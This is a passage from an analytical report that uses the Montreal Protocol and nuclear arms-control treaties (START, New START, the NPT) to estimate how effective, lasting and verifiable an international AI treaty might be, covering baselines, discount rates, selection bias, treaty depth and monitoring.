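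EPA's estimate of avoided deaths also rose sharply. In May 1987 the White House Council of Economic Advisers used an earlier EPA risk assessment in a memo on the costs and benefits of CFC controls. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, cited EPA's estimate that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20% would avoid 992,900 American deaths, and put the effect of a further 30% cut at another 78,700. Fifteen months later, EPA's figure for the same cuts and the same population was more than three times as high. Even with the lower estimate, Moore's ratio for the first step was about 100 to 1, counting only avoided deaths as benefits. According to a senior participant quoted by Sunstein, this analysis was a major break in the Reagan administration's debate over whether to support strict controls.

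The benefits come much later than the costs, so the ratio depends heavily on the discount rate. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at 2% a year, but only $7,600 at 5%. When EPA raised its rate from 2% to 6%, the value of the avoided deaths fell from $3,440 billion to $54 billion, while the costs fell from $21 billion to $5 billion. EPA gives the resulting ratio as about 12 to 1. For the same treaty, chemistry and industry, the ratio is about 7 with a 6% rate and $2 million per life, and about 1,350 with a 1% rate and $12 million per life.

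The overall ratio of 170 also doesn't show how the benefits vary with the treaty's strictness. EPA estimated that freezing CFC use alone would have produced $3,314 billion in benefits for $7 billion, a ratio of over 470. Moving from a freeze to the treaty's full terms added $261 billion in benefits and $14 billion in costs, a ratio of 19. The extra step was still worthwhile, but someone deciding how strict to make a treaty needs the ratio for that step, because the overall ratio greatly overstates the return on added strictness.

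The benefit-cost ratio for a treaty that exists and holds is e × L / C. The very high American ratio therefore doesn't imply a very high e, since a very large L or a very small C could also produce it. An analyst should instead calculate e from the physical harm. EPA projects that the treaty prevents 3.65 million of 3.74 million deaths, so e is about 0.98. But this assumes that nobody would have done anything to reduce the harm without the treaty.

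### What the United States could have achieved alone

That assumption is hard to believe because it requires governments to let CFC use grow for decades while half the ozone layer disappears and skin cancer becomes far more common. Smith and colleagues used a similar baseline and acknowledge that it ignores measures some countries might have taken without a treaty. They also tested a milder alternative, in which controls begin twenty years late, in 2007. The delay causes up to 198,000 additional deaths. If the realistic alternative to a treaty in 1987 was the same treaty in 2007, acting early accounts for at most 59% of the 333,500 deaths avoided.

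EPA provides another scenario, in which the United States makes the cuts the treaty required and no other country acts. The table combines EPA's results with the ozone loss figures that Sunstein reports for 2050 and 2100.

| | No controls | United States alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2075 | 50% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
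| Additional deaths, Americans born before 2075 | 3.74 million | 2.54 million | 0.09 million |
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

The United States would have secured 38% of the headline benefit by acting alone. If it would have done so without the treaty, the treaty added the remaining 62%, or $2,202 billion.

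On these figures, the treaty brought Americans $2,202 billion in benefits at no extra cost to them, so the ratio has no finite value. Dividing $2,202 billion by $21 billion gives a ratio of 105, but the $21 billion is the cost of cuts that the United States would have made anyway. The treaty's extra costs fell on other countries, and EPA didn't count those.

American action alone would mainly have delayed ozone loss. It would have prevented almost half of the loss in 2075, but by 2100 nearly all of it would have happened anyway because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. The 50% figures are a cap that EPA imposed because of its model's limits, so the true gap in 2100 may be wider. For Americans born after 2075, acting alone yields only 8% of the treaty's benefit. The 38% therefore also depends on the discount rate. With a 6% rate and $2 million per life, which give more weight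 to the early decades, acting alone provides over half of the benefit from avoided deaths.

Sunstein argues that the United States had every reason to act alone, since the domestic benefits were 65 times the costs. It had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But little happened between 1980 and 1982, and in 1982 members of the American delegation said that they would not have banned the spray cans if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. American producers also feared losing business to foreign rivals. If the chance of unilateral action was 50%, the treaty's expected contribution was the headline benefit of $3,575 billion minus half of the $1,373 billion benefit of acting alone, or 81% of the headline benefit.

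None of this changes e very much. If the United States would have acted on its own, the expected harm without a treaty (L) drops from 3.74 million deaths to 2.54 million. The treaty still prevents all but 90,000 of them, so e only falls from 0.98 to 0.96. For e to drop to 0.5, countries acting on their own would have had to prevent about 95% of the original deaths. An analyst who borrows e can therefore tolerate a fairly large error in the baseline that would undermine a borrowed benefit total or number of lives saved, provided that countries wouldn't have solved almost the whole problem by themselves.

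### Whether other countries would have cut anyway

Some economists have argued that countries were doing a good deal by themselves. Many reduced their CFC emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether self-interest could explain these early cuts. The ozone layer is a pure public good, meaning that no country can keep others from benefiting from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Under what economists call Nash behaviour, each country considers only its own interests and takes the contributions of others as given. Theory predicts that richer countries and countries whose people care more about the environment will then contribute more to such a good.

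The cuts of the late 1980s fitted this prediction. In an earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch reported that national income and two variables representing national tastes explained most of the variation in cuts between countries. If these factors fully explain the cuts, the treaty's first targets largely formalized what governments already intended to do, and its early effect was close to zero.

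Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that most of the emissions data were imputed, meaning that gaps in the records were filled with estimates. The data showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations, and Wagner suspected that the imputation method had helped to create the neat relationship between cuts and income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had these data and would have responded to them. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about how governments choose, but it is less helpful for measuring the treaty's effect on the ozone layer, which depends on actual emissions.

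The early cuts are also hard to interpret, and better data wouldn't fix that. Countries that expect a treaty may start cutting before it binds them, and Sunstein notes that it is unclear how many of the early cuts would have happened without that prospect. The cuts could be consistent with self-interest and still be partly a response to the expected treaty.

Other tests give mixed results. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had an effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, examined whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding, in which a country leaves others to do the work. That fits Sunstein's view that ozone was never a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting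 whatever the others do. But this result concerns only ratification, so it can't show how much the treaty reduced emissions.

The case for a larger treaty effect relies mainly on the amendments of the 1990s, which came after the period that Murdoch and Sandler studied. Western Europe's position in 1987 also suggests that self-interest would not have led every rich country to make deep cuts. The European Community wanted only a freeze while the United States proposed a 95% cut, and the treaty's 50% cut was a compromise.

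The restrictions on trade with non-members probably mattered too. Jehn explains in a blog post on the treaty's history that the restrictions also covered products containing the chemicals, so a country that stayed out risked losing export markets as well as supplies. The pressure to join grew as more producing countries became members.

Developing countries had the least reason to act alone. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population were responsible for over 90% of CFCs. Sunstein reports that the fund for poorer members started with about $400 million, and argues that such payments were necessary because these governments did not think the domestic benefits justified the cuts.

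EPA's projections suggest that developing countries' membership mattered little to the benefits for Americans. When EPA assumed that almost no developing countries would take part, instead of 65%, the value of avoided American deaths fell by less than 2%. This is partly because EPA also assumed that new technology would spread to countries outside the treaty and roughly halve the growth of CFC use in the developing ones. The payments achieved little if the substitutes would have spread that easily anyway, but they may have achieved a great deal if poorer countries needed the money and the trade pressure to adopt them.

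A good part of the early cuts in rich countries would probably have happened anyway, and the treaty probably had more effect on the later phase-out and on cuts in poorer countries. None of these studies gives a reliable percentage for how much of the cuts the treaty caused.

### Why the cuts were cheap

CFCs were a small part of the world economy. According to *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018), five firms dominated global production: DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. Governments could therefore restrict most of the world's supply by regulating these firms. CFCs were also just one of each firm's many products, and not an especially profitable one, so the firms had less to lose from restrictions.

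Producers resisted at first. In the 1970s a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". By 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein says the reasons for the change remain unclear, but commercial interest probably played a part. DuPont had made progress on substitutes, and American producers complained that the US spray-can ban had given European firms an unfair advantage. A treaty would also restrict those firms and create a worldwide market for the substitutes.

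For some uses, the alternatives turned out to be cheaper than CFCs. Spray-can manufacturers that switched to hydrocarbon propellants cut their raw material costs by up to 80%, and Environment Canada puts the total saving at $5.3 billion by 2060. Many electronics firms found they could clean components with much less solvent. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning was harder, and accounts for $95 billion of the $235 billion total cost. Smith and colleagues conclude that early studies overestimated the costs because they missed many later innovations and underestimated how much international cooperation and technology transfer would help.

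Low costs raise the treaty's benefit-cost ratio, but they also make it more likely that countries and companies would have switched to substitutes without a treaty. For example, Smith and colleagues count the spray-can savings in the treaty's favour, yet a manufacturer that can cut the cost of its materials by 80% has a strong reason to switch anyway, and American firms had done so years earlier. The treaty may also have helped to make substitutes cheap, because companies had more reason to invest in them once they could expect to sell them worldwide. In that case, a low C is partly a result of the treaty, and an analyst shouldn't assume that costs would have been as low without it.

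Cheap substitutes didn't always lead to quick action. Members later added the pesticide methyl bromide to the treaty, but a powerful lobby of American farmers won an exemption for cases where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". According to Jehn, the exemption delayed the phase-out by several years, although research had already indicated that no such disruption would occur.

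## What arms control is known to have changed

EPA could estimate the Montreal Protocol's effectiveness because it had a harm to count (skin cancer deaths) and a model that linked CFCs to that harm. Nobody has an equivalent for nuclear weapons. People who say that arms control worked may mean that states got rid of weapons, that they saved money, that fewer of them tried to build the bomb, or that nuclear war became less likely or less deadly. Each claim needs its own measure and baseline, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. The historical record provides the least evidence about the effect on nuclear war, but that effect matters most for the comparison with AI, because proposals like Scher and colleagues' treaty also aim to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

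### Weapons removed

The effect of arms control is usually measured by the change in a country's stock of warheads. *Racing Towards Risk*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (Caughley, 2025), gives the American peak as 31,000 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet peak as an estimated 40,000 in 1986. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) put the totals in January 2026 at 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, which are 84% and 86% below those peaks.

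Treaties did not cause all of this decline. Caughley attributes it to unilateral steps as well as agreements, and to separate their effects an analyst would need to know how many weapons each country would have kept without the agreements. Russia would probably have kept far fewer than the Soviet Union did. Willett (2003) points out in *Costs of Disarmament—Disarming the Costs* that many of the long-range weapons the 1991 START treaty required Russia to destroy were near the end of their working lives. The Russian defence budget also fell by 62% between 1992 and 1998. Some of the largest cuts happened outside any treaty. Russia may have withdrawn or scrapped as many as 18,000 short-range nuclear weapons, though nobody verified this, whereas START reduced American long-range warheads from about 8,000 to 6,000.

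The United States also paid for much of the dismantling in the former Soviet states through a programme called Cooperative Threat Reduction, under which those states had deactivated 5,829 warheads by April 2002. Ukraine, which could have become the world's third-largest nuclear power, gave up its weapons with this help, as did Kazakhstan and Belarus. START set targets and deadlines, but Russia struggled to cover the cost of meeting them, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction was due to the treaty and how much to the aid.

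The result also depends on which weapons one counts. SIPRI's total for the United States fell by 135 during 2025, but the entire decline was in retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and the usable stockpile stayed at 3,700. New START, the last treaty in the series, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox, 2026) cites independent estimates of 1,770 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,718 for Russia. Because of the bomber rule, these figures were consistent with the treaty. New START did not limit warheads in storage.

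### Money saved

A treaty saves a country money if maintaining the weapons it gives up would have cost more than carrying out the treaty. Willett estimates that START saved the United States roughly $640 million a year, or up to $4.5 billion from 1994 to 2001. Verification cost about $58 million a year, and the United States spent another $2.5 billion helping the former Soviet states meet their START obligations. The net saving is given as $1.23 billion in Willett's summary and as $1.52 billion for 1991 to 2001 in the preface to the same report. Either figure is about 0.05% of the $2.63 trillion the United States spent on its military in that period.

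Such a small net saving is sensitive to which costs are counted. The American aid programme cost over $7 billion, partly for purposes other than START, such as keeping nuclear material from smugglers. Charging all of it to the treaty would turn the saving into a loss of almost $3 billion. One could also argue that the treaty's costs should be lower, since governments eventually have to dismantle old weapons with or without a treaty. Willett therefore excludes ordinary dismantling but includes the extra work that START required, such as blowing up missile silos to a depth of six metres to prevent their reuse.

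The estimated savings depend even more on the baseline than on the accounting. Willett argues that they should be measured against a world in which the United States rejects arms control and rearms. Knox, relying on the Congressional Budget Office, says that unconstrained competition with Russia would add hundreds of billions of dollars to the cost of the American nuclear programme. If START prevented a race on that scale, it saved far more than it cost. But Russia could barely afford to dismantle its missiles in the 1990s, let alone build many more, so such a race is a much more plausible baseline for 2026 than for the decade in which Willett measured the savings.

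Money saved lowers C, the treaty's cost, but it doesn't help an analyst estimate e, its effectiveness.

### Fewer states seeking weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. One way to measure its effect is to compare how often members and non-members start trying to build nuclear weapons.

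A treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. Suppose 90 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 10 do. If the 90 join and the 10 stay out, no member will ever seek the bomb, and the treaty will look perfect even though it changed nobody's behaviour. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes other possibilities. A country that wants the bomb may join reluctantly because its allies insist, then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. Or one government may join and a later one regret it, but stay in because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains these countries, but outsiders can't reliably tell them apart from countries that never wanted the bomb, because they all have reason to claim they never did.

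Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in their 2016 study *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, and used this and other variables as a guide to its underlying interest in nuclear weapons. They then matched observations, each covering one country in one year, that were very similar on these measures but differed in treaty membership. A regression on the matched sample put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

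This 83% reduction is the closest thing in arms control to a measured value of e. If the yearly chances stayed constant, a non-member would have about a 50% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons within a decade, and a member about 11%.

The 83% estimate is uncertain, partly because matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has every reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result, but smaller ones could still mean that the true effect is well below 83%. There are also few cases, and researchers disagree about when some of the secret programmes started and stopped. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant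 relationship. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term that the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for questions that even an ideal experiment could not settle.

The matching could also understate the effect. If a country outside the treaty loses interest in the bomb because its rival has joined, the study counts it as a non-member that didn't seek weapons, which makes membership look less important. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. It seems likely that the treaty prevented some countries from seeking weapons, though the 83% figure is too precise to apply elsewhere.

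### A lower chance or toll of nuclear war

Weapons, budgets and secret programmes matter mainly because they might lead to war. The natural measure of harm is expected deaths, which is the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. To estimate a treaty's effect, an analyst would need to know the chance of war and the death toll both with and without the treaty.

We can't read the chance of nuclear war from the record because there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Suppose the yearly risk would have been 1% without arms control, and treaties halved it to 0.5%. The chance of no war over 50 years is 61% at the higher risk and 78% at the lower one. Peace is likely in both cases, so observing it is weak evidence of which risk the world faced. An analyst who first thought it equally likely that the treaties had halved the risk or done nothing should be only 56%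 confident, after 50 years of peace, that they halved it. Reaching 95% confidence would take more than 580 years of peace.

Comparing periods with and without treaties also doesn't show whether treaties reduced the risk of nuclear war. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and the first limits on long-range weapons came in 1972. There was no nuclear war in those 23 years either, and even with a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of avoiding one was 79%. The record is evidence against very high risks, since a yearly risk of 5% would have left only an 8% chance of 50 years without a nuclear war. But the risk could have been low all along, with or without treaties.

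Near misses are hard to use as additional data because people who were in the room interpret them very differently. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in a hundred. Expert surveys aren't much better. When a US senator's office asked 79 specialists in 2005 for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Only 18 of them gave answers in the most common range, 1% to 9%.

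Estimating the toll of a nuclear war is also difficult. The American military studied blast damage closely because it needed to plan attacks, but it paid much less attention to fires and the collapse of services such as power and water. Researchers still disagree on how far smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests. Scouras concludes that researchers can estimate only a minimum toll, and that the true toll could be much higher.

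Experts disagree on whether fewer weapons mean less risk. Scouras says we often do not know whether measures such as reducing arsenals do more good than harm. Smaller arsenals would probably make the worst possible war less deadly. But deterrence depends on fear of war's consequences, so leaders who expect a less terrible war may be more willing to risk one.

An invented example shows how this could change the sign of e. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would kill a billion people, so expected deaths are 10 million a year. A treaty halves the toll of such a war but makes war more likely, by an amount that nobody could learn from counting warheads. If the yearly chance rises to 1.5%, expected deaths fall to 7.5 million and e is 0.25, but if it rises to 2.5%, expected deaths rise to 12.5 million and e is −0.25.

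Scouras describes two camps among deterrence analysts. One warns against further nuclear cuts, while the other supports them, with proposals ranging from a modest negotiated reduction to an American arsenal in the hundreds. Scouras favours slow, measured reductions that keep the United States level with Russia. Scouras also argues that attackers are deterred by the number of warheads that would survive a first strike, get through the defences and explode on their targets, so the size of the arsenal is the wrong thing to focus on.

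The type of weapon a treaty removes may therefore matter more than the number. Knox considers missiles in silos the most dangerous place to add warheads, because an enemy that strikes first can destroy several warheads with one of its own, and presidents would feel pressure to launch before an attack landed. On this view, a treaty that took warheads off silo-based missiles could reduce the risk of war more than a larger cut to submarines, which are much harder to find.

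Because the record is inconclusive, the available estimates rely on judgement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The median expert thought that six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%.

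An analyst could take these answers as an e of about 0.4 to 0.5, but they are opinions about future policies, not measurements of past treaties. The two most popular policies don't limit weapons. One is a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, and the other is a review by each nuclear-armed state of its own safeguards against accidental or inadvertent use. The median expert thought the network would reduce the risk by 25% but gave it a 15% chance of adoption, so its expected reduction is about 4%. Waiting until 2045 won't show whether the experts were right about the six policies, because by their estimates the world has a 95% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe without the policies and a 97.5% chance with them.

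Williams and colleagues converted the results of earlier surveys to yearly rates, which range from about 0.05% to 2.2%. The rates differ fortyfold partly because some surveys asked about any nuclear attack and others about a war that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Still, an analyst estimating L for nuclear war has little evidence except these judgements, and estimating e requires a further judgement about how a treaty would change them.

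### How long the treaties lasted

The record is much more useful for h, the share of the period for which a treaty holds.

| Treaty | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to present | 56 so far | – |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 to 2002 | 30 | US withdrawal |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 to 2019 | 31 | US withdrawal |
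| START | 1994 to 2009 | 15 | Expiry |
| New START | 2011 to 2026 | 15 | Expiry |

The four treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted 23 years on average, but that isn't a good forecast for a new one. Two of them had no end date and lasted until the United States withdrew. It left the intermediate-range treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a missile it banned. The other two had fixed terms. The parties could have extended START but let it expire after its initial 15 years, while they extended New START once, by the five years it allowed. These lifespans therefore partly reflect the terms negotiators chose. The NPT has already lasted longer than any of the four, and its final lifespan is unknown. The research group CEARCH has estimated a yearly rate of treaty reversal, which avoids some of these problems, but any such rate also depends on which agreements are counted.

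New START shows that a treaty can have more than one end date. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and nearly lapsed in 2021. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how Presidents Biden and Putin extended it by five years, two weeks after Biden took office. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but said it would still respect the limits. American officials later concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them. The treaty legally expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep the limits for another year. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep respecting the limits for as long as the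 United States did.

New START provided legal limits for 15 years but full verification for at most 12, and its limits may have influenced both countries after it expired. An analyst has to decide which of these matters for h. The treaty largely stopped working in 2023 if its main benefit was letting each side see what the other was doing, but it may still have had some effect after expiring in 2026 if the main benefit was restraint.

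No treaty has replaced it yet. The American government wants a new treaty that covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China has long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, though the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement at the Shenzhen summit in November left this condition out.

Arms reductions are easier to reverse after a treaty ends if the weapons were stored rather than destroyed. Under New START, the United States and Russia moved many warheads into storage, which they can redeploy quickly. Knox estimates that the United States could return 480 weapons to its bomber bases within weeks, load another 950 warheads onto submarines in about six months, and add 400 to its land-based missiles over several years. The deployed American force would roughly double, to as many as 3,500 weapons. The intermediate-range treaty and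 START required the destruction of missiles or silos, which takes longer to undo, so some of their effect outlasted them. An AI treaty that capped training runs but left the chips in place would have the same weakness as New START, because developers could start larger runs soon after it lapsed.

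## How much a few selected treaties can teach

The ozone treaty and the nuclear agreements are a very small sample, and they were not chosen at random. More cases would make an estimate based on them more precise. But if those cases were chosen the same way, any selection bias would remain, and analysts would become more confident in a biased estimate.

### One success in one case

Suppose treaties of a certain kind either succeed or fail, and an analyst wants to know how often they succeed. Before looking at any cases, the analyst treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The analyst then finds that one treaty succeeded. That result is four times as likely if the true rate is 80% as if it is 20%, so 80% now deserves four times as much weight as 20%. Reweighting every possible rate in this way after s successes in n cases gives a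 distribution with a mean of (s + 1) / (n + 2).

For one success in one case, the mean is 2/3, or 67%. The probability that the true rate is below r is r², so the middle 95% of the distribution runs from the square root of 0.025 to the square root of 0.975, or about 16% to 99%. The same method works for larger samples, but calculating the interval takes a computer.

| Successes | Cases | Mean | 95% interval |
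|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 16 to 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 57% | 22 to 88% |
| 30 | 50 | 60% | 46 to 72% |

The 67% also comes more from the prior than from the treaty. A uniform prior already has a mean of 50%, so the success added only 17 points. A sceptic whose prior has a mean of 20% (a Beta(1, 4) distribution) would move to 33% on the same evidence. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened with ozone and still give the next treaty very different chances of success.

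These intervals are valid only if the cases are independent, and the nuclear agreements clearly aren't. The same two governments negotiated the main ones, and an improvement or a crisis in their relations affected every agreement in force at the time. If the results of five treaties have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.7 independent cases.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) faced this problem in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the attempts of the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control. They warn that the whole episode is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock to decision-making could have changed its outcome. They therefore advise against using the outcome as the main evidence, and think one can learn more from the many moments when officials responded to information, formed beliefs and chose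 a strategy.

The United States presented the Baruch Plan in June 1946, and talks with the Soviet Union went on until the end of the year. But by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. This case shows that a government can keep negotiating for an agreement it no longer expects, which matters when estimating a, the chance of agreement. A single case can't show how often governments do this.

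Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. The two sides had conflicting interests around the world, their expectations were far apart, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. This makes the outcome even less informative, because an analyst can't tell which of these causes would be enough to make an AI agreement fail. Few other cases are available, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best analogy may be the efforts to put aviation under international control.

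### Successes that get cited

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases studied are not a fair sample of all cases. Suppose states have made 100 treaties of some kind, of which 20 succeeded and 80 failed. If writers looking for precedents cite half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, they will cite 10 successes and 4 failures. Someone who knew only the cited treaties would put the success rate at 71%, when it is 20%.

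Of the 14 cited cases, 10 are successes and 4 are failures, which gives a success rate of 71%, or odds of 2.5. If writers are ten times as likely to cite a success as a failure, the analyst can correct for this by dividing the odds by ten. That gives odds of 0.25, or a true success rate of 20%. If writers are only three times as likely to cite a success, the true rate is about 45%. The estimate depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

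A ratio of ten is probably too high for academic work on AI, where researchers also use failures such as the Baruch Plan as warnings. One of the works Hatz reviewed compares the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Another compares American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, some of which went badly. The ratio may be much higher in speeches and campaigns, where people who want a treaty have an obvious reason to mention the ozone agreements.

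States do much of the selecting before a researcher chooses any cases, because they decide which treaties to sign. Even a researcher who carefully cites failures will therefore miss the treaties that states never signed. Guest's five classes, for instance, contain only agreements that states reached.

### Treaties that ask for little

By the 1990s, several scholars of international law had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment plays little part. They concluded that violations usually come from ambiguous wording or a lack of administrative capacity, and that talking and technical help work better than sanctions. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted the finding about compliance but argued that the conclusion didn't follow.

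They compare it to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. She finds few in either district and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But an orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes by playing easier pieces. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the music, she can't tell from her count what the cuts did.

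States rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect everyone to break, so the treaties that exist tend to be ones that states are willing to follow. To correct for this, Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Depth matters because a treaty can have high compliance and little effect. Suppose one treaty requires a 5% cut in a pollutant, and the states that comply produce 95% of emissions. Another requires a 50% cut, but the states that comply produce only 60% of emissions. If the other states cut nothing, the first treaty reduces emissions by 4.75% and the second by 30%, about six times as much despite its worse compliance.

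Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading countries to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Without a treaty, each country would set a 100% tariff. Both gain if they both cut tariffs, but each could temporarily gain more by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut holds if each side knows that cheating would bring two periods of punishment. With the numbers they chose, even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

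Their historical examples mostly fit. The 1972 limits froze land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The 1979 limits would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required a great deal of its members, and they cheated extensively. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced.

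The missile agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s required deep cuts by Cold War standards but had little formal enforcement, which seems to count against the theory. Downs and colleagues respond that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it also shows how flexible the argument can be, because how deep a treaty looks depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude.

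The Montreal Protocol was classed as a shallow agreement on the basis of early work by Murdoch and Sandler and by Barrett, but that classification covers only the first round of cuts. The treaty's full history may support the theory better, since the later, deeper cuts came with a real penalty for countries that stayed out.

An AI agreement on general principles would be shallow, and states would probably comply with it. A cap on training compute that binds the leading companies would be deep almost by definition, because those companies want to exceed it. An analyst who applies the compliance rate for treaties in general to such a cap will probably overestimate compliance.

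### Treaties that states could monitor

Arms control agreements are also selected in another way. States rarely agree to stop arms races, even though the races waste money that both sides could spend on something else. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, is not enough on its own, because a state could always remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

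A workable agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a dangerous military advantage. Coe and Vaynman express the need for monitoring as an inequality. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, cheating doesn't pay if

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value of the agreement to the cheater, which it loses if caught or once its new weapons become known. G is what it gains from having the weapons, and k is the cost of building them.

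With invented values of 0.1 for p, 10 for S and 1 for k, the agreement is safe from cheating if d is at least 22% when G is 40, or at least 67% when G is 80. If a state feels secure only when monitoring would catch its own cheating no more than half of the time, the two sides can agree to give up the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one, even though both sides would be better off without either weapon. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, states could always find a level of monitoring that worked, however tempting the weapon.

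Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the two sides accepted inspections only when they thought these would reveal little else.

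These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the theory covers a lot of history by spending, though less by number of cases. The documents also can't rule out that negotiators sometimes used spying as an excuse to refuse a deal they disliked anyway.

If Coe and Vaynman's theory is right, the record of arms control comes mainly from weapons that were easy to count or safe to inspect. They expect limits to be harder where military technology closely resembles civilian technology, as with cyber weapons compared with warships. AI shares that difficulty. But they also expect inspections to be safer where facilities are large, slow and few, and where civilian firms run them in a country with a free press. The biggest data centres fit part of this description, in the United States more than in China. So it isn't obvious whether AI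 would be easy enough to count or safe enough to inspect for a treaty, and applying a success rate from past arms control to AI assumes that it would be.

### Was Montreal an easy case?

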